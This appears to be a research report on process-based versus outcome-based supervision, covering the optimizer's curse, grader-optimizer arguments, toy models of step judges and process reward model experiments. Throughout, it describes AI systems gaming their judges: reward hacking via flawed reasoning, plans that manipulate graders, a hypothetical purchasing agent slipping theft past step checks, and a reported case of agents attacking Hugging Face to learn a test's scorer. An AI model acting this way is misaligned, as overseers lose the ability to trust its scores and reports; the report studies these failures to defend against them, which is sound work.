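# Process-Based Supervision and the Exploitation of Outcome Judgments

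## Judging results and judging steps

Process supervision trains an AI system by giving feedback on the individual steps of its work, while outcome supervision gives feedback only on the final result. AI safety researchers are interested in process supervision because every judge makes mistakes, and a system trained to get high scores may learn to exploit those mistakes instead of learning the task. Advocates think that judging steps gives the system fewer mistakes to exploit. Critics reply that a judge of steps also makes mistakes, and that a system can learn to fool it too.

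The training method is reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times, a judge gives each attempt a number called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make whatever earned a high reward more likely. The algorithm uses only the rewards, regardless of what the designers intended. The judge may be a person, a second model trained to score work, or a program that compares an answer with a key. The policy is the model being trained, viewed as a rule that chooses the next step in each situation. A step is any action that receives its own judgment, such as a line of reasoning, a message or a call to a software tool.

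### A right answer with a wrong line

Suppose a club has 64 members, 16 of them children, and wants to give the children their proportional share of a 200-dollar budget. How much do they get? A language model writes five lines:

1. The club has 64 members, and 16 of them are children.
2. The children's share is therefore 16/64 of the money.
3. Cancel the 6 on top against the 6 below, which leaves 1/4.
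4. A quarter of 200 is 50.
5. The children get 50 dollars.

The answer of 50 is correct, but line three is wrong because crossing out a shared digit is not division. It gives the right value for 16/64 only by coincidence. With 26 children, the same method turns 26/64 into 2/4 and gives the children 100 dollars instead of 81.25. Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) use this cancellation in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* to illustrate what they call a false positive, a solution that reaches the correct answer through unsound reasoning.

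An outcome judge compares the solution's answer, 50, with the 50 in the answer key and returns a 1. The algorithm applies that 1 to the whole solution, so all five lines become more likely, including the faulty cancellation. A solution that properly divided 16 and 64 by 16 would also earn a 1, so training would not favor it over the faulty one. Conversely, if four sound lines are followed by a slip in the fifth, the solution earns a 0, which counts against the sound lines as much as against the slip.

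A step judge reads the lines one at a time and returns 1, 1, 0, 1, 1. Lines four and five pass because they follow correctly from a quarter, though a stricter judge might fail them for resting on line three. Either way the algorithm now has a number that singles out the cancellation. (When the step judge is itself a trained model, researchers call it a process reward model; an outcome reward model gives one score to a whole solution.)

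Mang and colleagues had four annotators review solutions from a four-billion-parameter model that had been trained on outcome rewards alone. They sorted its false positives, solutions with correct answers but flawed reasoning, into six types. The most common was ignoring a condition that happened to hold, such as dividing by x without checking that x is not zero. Another was the "miracle step", where a derivation goes off course and the correct expression then appears without justification. To investigate the cause of miracle steps, the researchers made the model answer without any reasoning and looked at its 64 most likely answers. The correct one was among them for 83% of the miracle-step problems, compared with 63% for the other types. They think memorized answers are part of the explanation. If so, the outcome reward gave recalled answers the same credit as derived ones.

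Stronger models also produced false positives. On 32 questions, GPT-5 did so in 4 of 29 cases and o4-mini in 12 of 25. But the researchers had picked those questions because the small model reached the right answer only through unsound reasoning, so the rates are weak evidence about ordinary problems. Both models are also now old.

Two later papers give broader counts. *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (2026) examined three models with seven or eight billion parameters and found flawed reasoning behind 44% to 63% of their correct answers to grade-school arithmetic problems. Reasoning counted as flawed if its automatic score fell below a chosen cutoff, so a different cutoff would change these figures. *GRACE* (2026), a benchmark for reasoning about a supplied text, found that 49.5% of reasoning traces with at least one step unfaithful to the text still reached the correct answer.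 In some of these, the model corrected its error a step or two later and adjusted its conclusion. In others, it relied on memorized facts that happened to match the expected answer, and checking only the final answer does not distinguish these cases.

### Reward hacking

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, defines reward hacking as getting a high reward in a way the system's designer would not want if they understood it. The definition doesn't require intent, so a policy that learned digit-cancelling because it was sometimes rewarded is reward hacking, even if nothing in the model represents the judge.

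A little notation helps to show where the trouble lies. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, write r\*(x, y) for the value that the designers would really place on output y for task x, and r̃(x, y) for the reward that training actually uses. The difference between them is the proxy gap:

Δ(x, y) = r\*(x, y) − r̃(x, y)

Suppose the club's treasurer, who wants a model that can do fractions, values a sound solution at 1 and the digit-cancelling one at 0. The outcome judge gives both a 1, so the gap is 0 for the sound solution and −1 for the digit-cancelling one. Reward hacking occurs when training shifts the policy toward outputs that score high on r̃ while r\* falls. It can occur only if some outputs have a negative gap, and it gets worse when those outputs are easier to produce than good ones.

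Answer keys and unit tests seem to be the safest judges, since persuasive wording doesn't affect whether an answer passes. Training on such automatic checks is called reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards. Wang and colleagues argue that these checks are too narrow because they ignore everything before the answer, so a valid derivation and a guess with invented working get the same score. Judges that check each step can also miss errors. A hurried judge might well pass line three because 16/64 does equal 1/4.

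In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test, a large group of OpenAI's agents, which act on computers as well as write text, attacked the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that the agents' main motive seemed to be learning how the test's scorer worked, rather than stealing the answers.

### Where the idea came from

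Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, described an early version of process-based supervision in a 2014 essay, preserved on Arbital as *Approval directed agents*. He imagines a human called Hugh and an agent called Arthur. Before acting, Arthur estimates how Hugh would rate each available action if Hugh considered it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. Because Arthur predicts the ratings, Hugh seldom has to give any. Christiano contrasts Arthur with a goal-directed agent, which takes whatever action leads to the result it is pursuing.

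Christiano acknowledges that the arrangement limits Arthur to actions that look good to both Hugh and Arthur. In chess, Arthur will play the moves Hugh thinks are strong instead of the moves that are actually strong. In return, the scheme's failures are supposed to be mild. If Hugh is apathetic and rates actions carelessly, Arthur becomes a careless worker and somebody notices, whereas a goal-directed agent with a slightly wrong goal has a reason to hide the problem.

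Christiano also saw how Arthur might exploit the ratings. Hugh may approve of an action because he doesn't understand it, and an agent that maximizes his approval might find and take that action. Christiano's answer was to have approval guide Arthur's thinking as well as its behavior, so that Arthur would run a calculation only because Hugh would give a high rating to the decision to run it. Hugh would give a low rating to a decision to search for flaws in his judgment. The argument is informal, and Christiano thought the most important question to follow up was probably whether anyone could build such an agent without it developing internal goals.

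Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun of Ought, the organization behind the AI research assistant Elicit, published the best-known statement of the contrast between process and outcome in April 2022. They said the idea was not original to them and gave most of the credit to Christiano and Jonathan Uesato. Their post places machine-learning systems on a spectrum from outcome-based to process-based. Designers tune an outcome-based system as a whole against a measure of final results. They build a process-based system from "human-understandable task decompositions" and supervise the reasoning steps directly.

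Stuhlmüller and Byun point out that engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work, although nobody had watched a series of similar telescopes succeed. They trusted it because the deployment plan and the modules made sense. A system that reviews the literature on iron supplements could earn trust the same way. One part clarifies the question, another finds candidate papers, others check whether each study was a randomized trial and whether its risk of bias is tolerable, and a last part combines the studies that pass. People can demonstrate each of these tasks and grade attempts at it.

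Most real systems would fall between pure outcome-based and pure process-based supervision. With outcome-based supervision, an AI that advises a business is trained on returns and learns to prefer decisions that look good in hindsight. With process-based supervision, it learns to imitate decisions that look good to a human supervisor beforehand, after careful analysis. A mixed system would shortlist options that look good beforehand, then use a predictor of long-term returns to choose among them.

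Ought offered two reasons to prefer supervising a system's process over its outcomes. Process supervision makes AI usable where outcome data arrive too late or never, as with thirty-year forecasts. And if designers don't need to look at outcomes, they avoid the risk of a system gaming their outcome measures.

If taken literally, the second reason is close to a tautology, because nobody can inflate a score that nobody computes. The argument therefore depends on how the designers tell good steps from bad ones without an outcome measure. Someone has to approve the steps, and a policy in training can learn to produce whatever gets approved. Stuhlmüller and Byun's fuller answer is that each component should have a role people understand, good arguments that it will fill that role, and as little opaque computation as possible. They doubted this arrangement would be stable. They wrote that a team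 can nearly always improve a modular system on some overall metric by tuning the parts jointly, and that the parts then no longer mean what they used to mean.

Holden Karnofsky (2022), in *How might we align transformative AI if it's developed very soon?*, describes a version of process-based supervision in which the AI is trained to produce a plan for achieving X that looks good to humans. The reward depends on whether the plan looks good, not on how well it works when someone carries it out. On Karnofsky's account, the AI can then manipulate only the judgment of the person reading the plan. This gives it much less to manipulate than a reward based on apparent results, where it could exploit anything in the world that might make a plan appear to have succeeded.

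Karnofsky's version of process-based supervision allows the AI to think in ways no human can follow, which Ought's version is meant to avoid. The physicist and AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes missed this difference at first, and found it only through a 7,000-word comment thread with Karnofsky. *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision” / MONA*, which Byrnes published in 2023, describes the procedure. The AI thinks for a limited time, cut off from the internet and from people, then proposes a step, such as sending a particular email. Occasionally, the overseers pause everything before the email goes out, assess the proposal, and update the model on that assessment alone. The update applies only to the thinking done since the previous step ended, and the AI then continues. It could brainstorm incomprehensibly for five hours, and the training would still count as process-based in Karnofsky's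 sense.

### Three practices under one name

"Process supervision" can mean building a system out of parts that people understand, or never training on a signal that depends on real-world consequences. In work on mathematical reasoning, it commonly means that a judge scores each step while the algorithm still maximizes the total score. The argument for why process supervision would resist exploitation is different for each meaning.

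The case for trusting a system made of understood parts rests on people knowing what each part does. A part that only checks whether a study was randomized has little room to scheme, and people can inspect its output. The case weakens as the parts become harder to understand, or when someone tunes them jointly for an overall score.

When a judge scores each step and the scores are added up, the protection comes from the judge's accuracy on each step. But ordinary reinforcement learning credits a step with its own reward plus the rewards that come after it, often with a discount on the later ones. In the club example, with no discount, the cancellation in line three scores 0 but leads to two easy lines worth 1 each, so its credit is 0 + 1 + 1 = 2. If the model cannot reduce fractions properly, and its only alternative is a true but useless line ("16/64 is less than a half") followed by two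 lines that score 0, that line's credit is 1 + 0 + 0 = 1. Training then favors the cancellation even though the judge has marked every line correctly. Farquhar and colleagues found that step-level rewards under ordinary reinforcement learning leave room for hacks spread over several steps.

If the algorithm credits each line only with its own score, the preference flips and the true line wins by 1 to 0. This is Karnofsky's rule expressed in numbers. When the steps are emails and purchases instead of lines of working, the rule means that training doesn't reward a manipulative email for having succeeded. This protection works even if overseers don't notice the manipulation afterwards, but it depends on their judgment beforehand, and Byrnes grants that such training would teach an AI to write proposals that look better than they are. The club example also shows a drawback, since the winning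 line was useless. Farquhar and colleagues address this by having the overseer also score how useful a step looks for the rest of the task.

The experiments in later sections test step scores with a total, and training that keeps consequences out of the signal.

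## How an optimizer finds a judge's mistakes, in whole plans and in single steps

When a judge makes mistakes and someone picks the option with the highest score, that score tends to be too high. Suppose the club's treasurer can run one of three fundraisers and asks a consultant to estimate what each would bring in. The true figure is 500 dollars for all three. The consultant's estimates are too high as often as too low, and the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 100 dollars, so about two-thirds of the estimates land within 100 dollars of the truth. If the treasurer picks the fundraiser with the highest estimate, that estimate will average 585 dollars, which is 85 more than the event will bring in.

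Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. Each of the consultant's estimates is unbiased, and the bias comes entirely from choosing the highest. It grows with the number of options, but only slowly if the errors are normal. With ten equally good fundraisers, the top estimate averages 654 dollars. DasGupta, Lahiri and Stoyanov (2014), in *Sharp Fixed n Bounds and Asymptotic Expansions*, calculated the average maximum for much larger numbers of normal draws, and their figures imply 804 dollars for 500 fundraisers and 986 for a million.

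Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer’s Curse*, gives a short proof that works for errors of any shape, as long as the estimates are unbiased. Write v for an option's true value and ṽ for its estimate. Let "pick" be the option with the highest estimate and "best" the option with the highest true value. Then

ṽ(pick) − v(pick) ≥ ṽ(pick) − v(best) ≥ ṽ(best) − v(best)

The left inequality holds because the best option is worth at least as much as the pick, and the right one because the pick's estimate is at least as high as the best option's. The last expression averages zero, so the pick's overestimate averages zero or more.

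The average overestimate is largest when the options are equally good. If the three fundraisers would bring in 400, 500 and 600 dollars, the treasurer picks the right one 73% of the time, and the average overestimate falls to 54 dollars. The original 2006 paper gave a figure equivalent to 22 dollars. In *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"*, Smith and Winkler (2007) attribute that figure to an error in their simulation. The curse therefore fades more slowly as the options' values move apart than the 2006 paper suggested.

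Errors that all options share don't affect the choice. A consultant who adds 50 dollars to every estimate misleads the treasurer about the takings, but not about which event to run. An optimizer can only exploit errors that differ between options, such as extra marks for confident wording.

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to pull each estimate towards what the treasurer would have expected beforehand. If fundraisers average 500 dollars and their true takings vary as much as the consultant's errors do, an estimate of 700 should become 600. This corrects the treasurer's expectations, but applying the same discount to every option leaves the ranking, and therefore the choice, unchanged. A discount changes the choice only if the treasurer knows which estimates are less reliable. Ben-Haim asks where the probabilities for such a calculation are supposed to come from.

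### Agents that aim at the evaluation

In 2022 two alignment researchers used the optimizer's curse to argue against a family of AI designs in which one part of the system proposes plans and another part, the grader, evaluates them. Their target was the grader-optimizer, an agent whose main or only aim is a high evaluation. The grader could be a person, a trained model or a formula that the agent computes while planning, so the agent doesn't have to break into anything and change its marks for the argument to work. It has four premises:

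1. The agent aims at high evaluations, and cares about the thing evaluated only as a means to them.
2. Any grader that people can build will give some plans far higher scores than they deserve.
3. The more plans an agent considers, the more likely it is that the top-scoring plan owes its place to the grader's errors.
4. A capable agent can consider a huge range of plans, and can study the grader to work out where its errors are.

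It follows that a capable grader-optimizer will find plans that fool the grader, and will carry them out.

The researchers illustrated this with a mother whose son fools around at school. She can make him care about working hard and behaving well (a value-child), or about doing whatever she would evaluate as working hard and behaving well (an evaluation-child). At first this makes no difference. But the mother has a crush on the gym teacher, and without realizing it she gives slightly higher ratings to plans that involve being near that teacher. The evaluation-child notices this and works a little less. As he becomes much more intelligent, he studies how his mother arrives at her ratings, and eventually discovers that if he draws certain scribbles on a blackboard with his head tilted at 63 degrees, his mental model of her returns a rating of ten million, where a good plan used to get an eight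 or a nine. An equally intelligent value-child has no reason to look for the scribbles, since drawing them isn't hard work.

The argument depends mostly on the premise that graders make very large errors. If errors are normally distributed, the best-looking of a billion plans is overrated by only about six standard deviations, which is bad but far less than scoring a plan at ten million instead of eight. The Cauchy distribution also has a single central peak but produces extreme values much more often. A formula in DasGupta and colleagues gives the median of the largest of n Cauchy draws as about 0.46n, which is 46 for a hundred draws and 460 million for a billion. With errors like these, an agent that searches widely will choose plans almost entirely on the basis of the grader's mistakes. It's hard to tell from a sample of ordinary plans which distribution is closer to the truth, because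 extreme errors rarely appear in it.

The critics expected extreme errors because people are easy to manipulate. Suppose a plan's grade is whatever a group of humans would write down after thinking about it for 5,000 years. The critics argued that some possible plan would impair the humans' thinking so that they stop early and write down an enormous number. They were about 95% confident that nobody would train a grader that is secure against the kind of agent it has to grade, and about 90% confident even if the grader were somewhat smarter than the agent. They thought choosing a simpler goal wouldn't help, because even a grader for petting dogs would have to give sensible ratings to every plan that a superintelligent agent could come up with.

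The critics allowed an exception for a grader that gives 1 to a single, exactly specified sequence of actions and 0 to everything else. Such a grader leaves the agent nothing to exploit, but it requires people to work out the plan themselves first. Capping the scores helps less. It rules out a rating of ten million, but the critics expected many bad plans to get the top score along with the good ones.

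### What the argument covers

The critics were explicit that their argument is about what a finished agent wants, not about using a grader in training. A developer who rewards a model for collecting diamonds may end up with one that cares about diamonds, the developer's evaluations, or something else. Process supervision uses a grader in training, so the argument applies to it only if the training produces a grader-optimizer.

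Reward hacking can happen without a grader-optimizer, as the digit-cancelling model showed. Training is also a search in a sense, since it reinforces attempts that scored highly by mistake. But this search covers only attempts that the policy makes, and nobody is steering it towards the judge's weak points. A grader-optimizer would look for them deliberately. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face apparently did so to learn how their test's scorer worked, which suggests that this worry isn't purely theoretical, although behavior in one test doesn't establish an agent's ultimate goals.

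The critics also applied their argument to Christiano's approval-directed agents. One such agent, Arthur, is a grader-optimizer by design because he picks whatever action Hugh would rate most highly. The critics noted that Arthur chooses among actions, and that there are exponentially fewer actions than plans. They thought adversarial inputs would be a fairly minor problem if he had only a handful of possible actions. But if an action can be as rich as three paragraphs of English, they expected a smart agent to find actions that fool Hugh.

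With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10^800 possible three-paragraph texts of 200 words. Nearly all are gibberish, but the rest are still far too many for anyone to check. A single reasoning step or email can be that long, so dividing a task into steps doesn't by itself limit the judge to a small set of possible inputs.

### Whether instilled values avoid the problem

In the comment thread under the critique, another alignment researcher agreed that an agent might trick its evaluator, but asked what the alternative was. If a mother could reliably produce a value-child, the problem would be solved, but she might get an "almost-value-child" instead. Such a child might value doing challenging things, and enroll in ever harder courses while his grades fall. Whoever instills the values can also make mistakes. A developer might reward a model for a plan that produced pictures of diamonds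 because the pictures looked like diamonds. The model might then come to value pictures, and pursue them as effectively as a grader-optimizer pursues high marks.

The critics replied that values don't have to be perfect in the way a grader does. Someone obsessed with pink diamonds and someone obsessed with white ones will both make diamonds. Although a value-child can fall for a bad plan, he doesn't want to, so he will steer away from lines of thought that he expects to mislead him, whereas an evaluation-child actively looks for such plans.

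The commenter wasn't persuaded, arguing that a grader doesn't need to be perfect either, as long as it is robust enough that the agent it grades can't exploit its remaining errors. Imperfect values can also go badly wrong. Suppose an AI that values diamonds thinks of a cheaper manufacturing method that leaves some impurities in the stones. It has to decide how impure a stone can be and still count as a diamond, and its plans for greater efficiency test that boundary. The people who wanted diamonds would see this as very much like exploiting an error, even though the AI sees it as good engineering.

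They also disagreed about whether it helps to consider only a few plans. The critics pointed out that realistic agents think of a handful of options rather than search every possibility. The commenter replied that this isn't safe in itself, because some process had to produce those options. That seems right, and it matters for process supervision, where a trained policy may propose only one next step, but thousands of earlier judgments have shaped that proposal. If some of those judgments were wrong in the same direction, the proposal can already be the result of a long search for the judge's mistakes.

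An agent that avoids errors should be safer than one that seeks them out, other things being equal. I would put more weight on the critics' distinction between the two if anyone knew how to produce a value-child reliably. Process supervision is a proposal about training methods, and the distinction doesn't tell a developer which kind of agent a given method will produce. To evaluate that proposal, it's more useful to ask how much an agent can exploit when the judge looks at steps.

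### A toy model of step-by-step choice

The following toy model, which is original to this report and uses invented numbers, shows when a judge of steps is harder to exploit because it faces fewer inputs.

If an agent has to write a five-step plan and has 100 options for each step, there are 100^5, or ten billion, possible plans. If all of them are equally good, any difference between their scores comes from the judge's errors. Scoring every plan would take ten billion judgments, while choosing the highest-scoring option at each step takes only 500.

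Suppose the judge makes an independent error on each option for each step, with a standard deviation of s, and its error on a plan is the sum of the five. The plan with the highest total then consists of the highest-scoring option for each step, so the two methods choose the same plan. *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* gives a formula by which the largest of 100 normal draws is, on average, about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. The chosen plan's score is therefore too high by about 5 × 2.5s = 12.5s with either method, so judging single steps doesn't reduce the error, even though it cuts the number of judgments by a factor of 20 million.

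Step scores make it easier for the optimizer to find the judge's mistakes here. Suppose it samples 500 whole plans at random and keeps the one with the highest score (best-of-N selection). The error on a whole plan has a standard deviation of √5 × s, or 2.24s, and the largest of 500 normal draws averages 3.04 standard deviations above the mean, so the winning score is too high by about 6.8s. With the same 500 judgments, choosing step by step inflates the score nearly twice as much, because the optimizer can combine the highest-scoring option for each of the five steps without having to sample a plan that contains them all.

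Now suppose the judge errs only on combinations of steps, not on individual steps. For example, every paragraph of a proposal might be accurate, but their order might make readers overlook the cost. Each of the ten billion plans gets its own independent error, again with a standard deviation of 2.24s. An approximation from DasGupta and colleagues gives about 6.4 standard deviations for the largest of ten billion draws, so a search over whole plans inflates the winning score by about 14s. Errors on combinations don't affect step-by-step choice, so if the whole-plan judge later scored the resulting plan, the score would be right on average.

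| Where the judge errs | Search of all ten billion plans | Best of 500 random plans | Step-by-step choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| On individual steps | 12.5s | 6.8s | 12.5s |
| On combinations of steps | 14s | 6.8s | 0 |

Assuming normal errors may understate the difference in the bottom row. If errors on combinations followed a Cauchy distribution, the median inflation from searching all ten billion plans would be over four billion times the typical error. The equality in the top row doesn't depend on the distribution, since the highest sum always comes from the highest parts.

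Real judges make errors about single steps and about combinations of steps, and judging each step separately removes only the second kind. It also has a drawback that doesn't show up in the model, where all plans are equally good. Some flaws exist only in combinations, as when two lines of a budget are each reasonable but count the same donation twice. A judge who sees one line at a time can't be misled by the order of the lines, but also can't notice the double counting.

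The other possible benefit is a smaller s. The inflation is proportional to s, so a judge who is twice as accurate on each step halves it. Single steps are often easier to judge than whole plans. Most people who would accept a long solution could spot the faulty cancellation if they saw that line alone. Suppose the alternative is a whole-plan judge that errs only on combinations. If the agent can search all ten billion plans, step judging gives lower inflation only if the step judge's typical error on one step is less than about half of the whole-plan judge's typical error on a plan. If the agent samples only 500 whole plans, the step judge's error has to be less than about a quarter of the whole-plan judge's.

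A step isn't always easier to judge than a result, though. In chess, anyone who knows the rules can see who won, but only a strong player can tell whether the fifth move was good. When overseers have to predict how useful a step will be, s could well increase.

Step-by-step choice looks better, but no safer, if we drop the assumption that all plans are equally good. Suppose the options for each step differ in quality by as much as the judge's errors do, and the qualities add up across steps. Step-by-step choice then finds a plan that scores about 17.7s above average, of which half is real quality and half is error. The best of 500 random plans scores about 9.6s above average, split the same way. Step scores therefore roughly double both the developer's gain and the overestimate, which is a good reason to use them to improve performance, but not to prevent exploitation.

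### Plans that need several flaws

Many step judges pass or fail each step instead of scoring it on an open scale, and a single fail may be enough to reject the plan. This makes it hard for a plan that needs several bad steps to get through. Suppose an agent that handles a club's purchases can steal money only by inflating a quote, forging an approval and mislabeling the payment. If the judge misses each flaw 10% of the time, independently, it misses all three only 0.1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). A judge that gives the whole plan one verdict, and is also wrong 10% of the time, would approve the theft a hundred times as often.

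A plan with one flawed step gets past the step judge 10% of the time. In 1,000 tries at each kind of plan, about 100 of the single-flaw plans pass, compared with about one of the three-flaw plans. So if both kinds earn the same reward, nearly all the cheating that training reinforces will fit inside one step. This calculation only shows why step judging might help with hacks that need several steps while doing little to prevent single-step ones. Farquhar and colleagues give a formal treatment of multi-step hacks, and a later section covers their method.

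A three-flaw plan has only a 0.1% chance of passing, but after 1,000 tries there is a 63% chance that at least one has passed, and a training run can involve far more tries than that. Improving the judge helps a great deal, especially against plans with several flaws. If it misses each flaw 5% of the time instead of 10%, half as many single-flaw plans get through, and an eighth as many three-flaw plans.

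Independence is a strong assumption. A judge that misses a forged approval because it never checks signatures will miss the next forged signature too. In the extreme case, where the judge sees either all three flaws or none, the three-flaw plan passes 10% of the time, so needing three flaws instead of one adds no protection. A policy that learns which kind of flaw its judge overlooks can use only that kind in its steps.

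The 0.1% figure assumes that the policy learns only whether the whole plan passed. If it instead gets a score for each step, and the judge always gives the same step the same verdict, the policy can keep a flawed step that passed and work on the others. It then needs about ten tries per flaw, or about 30 in total if it works on them one at a time, instead of 1,000. Step scores help honest learners for the same reason.

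Rejecting every plan with a failed step also means rejecting some good plans. If the judge wrongly fails 5% of sound steps, a plan with five sound steps passes only 77% of the time. A developer who finds this too wasteful may prefer to add up the step scores, so that one low score doesn't rule out a plan. But then a flawed step can raise the total even when the judge catches it, as the digit cancellation did.

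### When the agent maximizes the total

Adding up step scores can also bring back the judge's errors on combinations of steps. A judge usually reads each step in the context of the earlier ones, so the score for step five may depend on all five choices. Suppose the purchasing agent begins by defining "verified supplier" so loosely that anyone qualifies. The judge gives this definition 0.6, where a careful one would have earned 0.9. But in each of the next four steps the agent buys something from a "verified supplier", and the judge scores each of those steps 0.2 higher than it otherwise would. The loose definition lowers the first score by 0.3 but raises the next four by 0.8 in total, so the plan scores 0.5 higher overall.

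As in the club example, maximizing the total score favors the worse step, while crediting each step only with its own score favors the better one. Here, though, the judge's later scores are mistaken because the loose definition has misled it. Even when the judge scores steps separately, an optimizer can still search over whole plans if the algorithm rewards it for the sum of the scores.

A decision tree has the same structure, with each choice leading to a new set of choices. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, mentions a paper on multi-level decision trees that came out a year after Smith and Winkler's and overlapped heavily with it. In the toy model, suppose the judge makes a new error at each step, which depends on all the choices so far. Taking the best-looking option each time still inflates the total by 12.5s. Searching for the highest total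 inflates it by between 12.5s and 14s, because the agent can accept a lower score early to reach a part of the tree where the judge's errors are more favorable. The difference is small if the errors are normally distributed, but it could be much larger if a few early steps, like the loose definition, change how the judge reads everything after them. A later section describes experiments with summed step scores that show how models raise the total in practice.

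## Step judges trained on human labels

How much an optimizer can gain from a step judge's mistakes depends on how many the judge makes, and most of the evidence on that comes from mathematics. In the best-known experiment, OpenAI's *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju et al., 2023) trained a process reward model (PRM) on human labels for individual steps, then tested how well it picked out correct solutions.

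### From marks to a score

The researchers had a version of GPT-4 write solutions to problems from MATH, a collection of competition mathematics, with one step per line. Human labelers then marked the steps as positive if they were correct and reasonable, negative if they were wrong or unreasonable, and neutral in doubtful cases, such as when a step was technically valid but a poor idea. The labelers knew the correct final answer but had no worked solution to compare against. OpenAI accepted only people who agreed with its own marks at least 75% of the time on trial questions.

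For nearly all the data, labelers stopped at the first negative step. In the club example, they would mark two lines positive and the cancellation negative, and never reach lines four and five. This saves work and avoids deciding whether a line that follows correctly from a bad line is itself correct. It also makes the comparison with outcome supervision fairer, because both kinds of feedback show whether a solution has a mistake, and the step labels add only where the first one is.

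The team then trained GPT-4 to predict the mark at the end of each step. The prediction is a probability, and the score of a whole solution is the product of the probabilities that its steps are correct:

score = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Suppose the PRM gives the five lines of the club solution 0.98, 0.97, 0.20, 0.95 and 0.97. The product is 0.18, while a sound solution with 0.97 on every line gets 0.86. High scores on later lines can't make up for the cancellation, although they could when the scores were added. Long solutions score lower, since twenty lines at 0.97 each multiply to 0.54.

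Lightman and colleagues counted neutral steps as correct when scoring, so a useless step lowered a solution's score very little. Early in the project, labelers rated several candidates for each next step, and the solution continued from a random positive one, or from a neutral one if none was positive. Solutions often got stuck in long runs of neutral steps that were reasonable but made little progress.

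### An earlier comparison on grade-school problems

About six months earlier, a DeepMind team had compared the two kinds of feedback in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman et al., 2022). The team trained a 70-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. One version learned from outcomes by training on its own solutions that reached the right answer. Another learned from process by imitating complete solutions that people had written. Each version answered by majority vote among 96 attempts.

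The two models got similar shares of answers wrong, 23.5% with outcome feedback and 22.3% with process feedback. But among solutions with correct answers, 19.8% of the outcome-trained model's contained a reasoning error, compared with 11.4% of the process-trained model's. In a problem about how many face masks a man uses in two days, one solution reached the correct answer of 12 by claiming that "there are 2 days in a day".

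When a learned judge selected among the attempts, the rates of wrong answers fell to 16.6% and 14.8%. Reasoning errors among right answers fell to 12.4% for the outcome-trained model and, for the process-trained model, to 4.4% with an outcome reward model (ORM) selecting the attempt and 3.5% with a PRM. The reasoning-error rates are rough because the raters often disagreed. The 19.8% figure is the average of 7.9%, which counts only errors both raters saw, and 31.7%, which counts errors either rater saw. The 11.4% figure is likewise the average of 4.8% and 18.0%.

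The large difference therefore came from imitating human solutions. Replacing the ORM with a PRM made hardly any difference, although the PRM had learned from only 1,560 labeled solutions. Uesato and colleagues found a likely reason. The ORM was trained only on whether final answers were right, yet its predictions matched the human step labels 85% of the time and its own training labels 77% of the time. They suspect that the ORM could spot a bad step more easily than it could work out the answer. They warn that this result may be specific to mathematics, where a wrong step usually leads to a wrong answer.

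In early experiments, the team also had a judge pick the best-looking step at each point instead of the best complete solution. This raised the rate of wrong answers by one or two percentage points. In the toy model, choosing step by step accumulates the judge's errors from every step, which may explain the increase, but the researchers did not investigate this.

### Results with 800,000 labels

Lightman and colleagues used a far larger training set, PRM800K, which has about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. They tested the PRM by best-of-N selection on 500 MATH problems held out of training. For each problem, a fixed model (the generator) wrote up to 1,860 solutions, the PRM scored them, and a program checked the final answer of the highest-scoring one.

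The PRM's choice was right on 78.2% of the problems, compared with 72.4% for an ORM and 69.6% for taking the most common answer. The PRM was ahead at every N, and its lead grew as N increased. Scoring each solution by its weakest step instead of the product of its step scores gave 77.6%, so the result depends little on which of the two methods is used.

The PRM also did best on 234 questions from recent American school exams and competitions, which came out after GPT-4's pretraining data was collected. Choosing among 100 solutions, it got 72.9% right, compared with 63.8% for the ORM and 61.3% for majority vote. On each of the calculus, chemistry and physics exams, the PRM did better than majority vote and the ORM did worse.

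This was not a like-for-like comparison. The ORM had trained on about ten times as many solutions, and the PRM on ones that the researchers had picked for being hard to judge. So they ran a smaller experiment, with models that had used roughly 200 times less computing power in pretraining. The large PRM stood in for the human labelers, which made labels cheap, and three kinds of small judge trained on identical solutions:

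- One kind learned from the large PRM's step marks, up to the first bad step.
- Another learned from a single verdict per solution, which was "correct" only if the large PRM passed every step.
- The third learned from an automatic check of the final answer.

Training on step marks gave the best results at every amount of data, and training on the large PRM's single verdict for each solution gave better results than training on the answer check. The gap between those two kinds of outcome label shows the harm from solutions that reach the right answer by bad reasoning, because the answer check passes them and the large PRM can fail them. The remaining advantage of step marks comes from showing where the mistake is. When a twenty-line solution is labeled only as wrong, the ORM has to infer which line caused the failure.

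The team used the same set-up to measure how much it helps to choose which solutions to label. They trained a weak PRM, had it score 1,000 solutions per problem, and filled 80% of the training set with the wrong-answer solutions it rated highest. They estimate that this made labeling 2.6 times as efficient as choosing solutions at random. Each of these solutions contains at least one step that the weak PRM overrated, so the labels target its errors. Retraining the weak PRM along the way was unstable and brought no gain, although it should have helped further.

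However, the method needs an answer key to identify which convincing solutions are wrong. PRM800K also used a key for this, and its labelers saw the correct answers, so the human step judgments in this experiment relied a good deal on outcomes. Where no key exists, developers would have to find the judge's mistakes some other way.

### What selection can and cannot reveal

By the optimizer's curse, a larger N should expose more of a judge's errors, and if some wrong solutions get extremely high scores, accuracy should eventually fall. On the easiest fifth of the MATH problems, the ORM did become slightly less accurate with more samples. Most samples on easy problems are right, so extra ones mainly add chances of finding a wrong solution that scores highly. The PRM's accuracy did not fall on the same problems, and its lead over the ORM across all problems grew with N. Together, these results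 are evidence that selection exploited the PRM's errors less than the ORM's.

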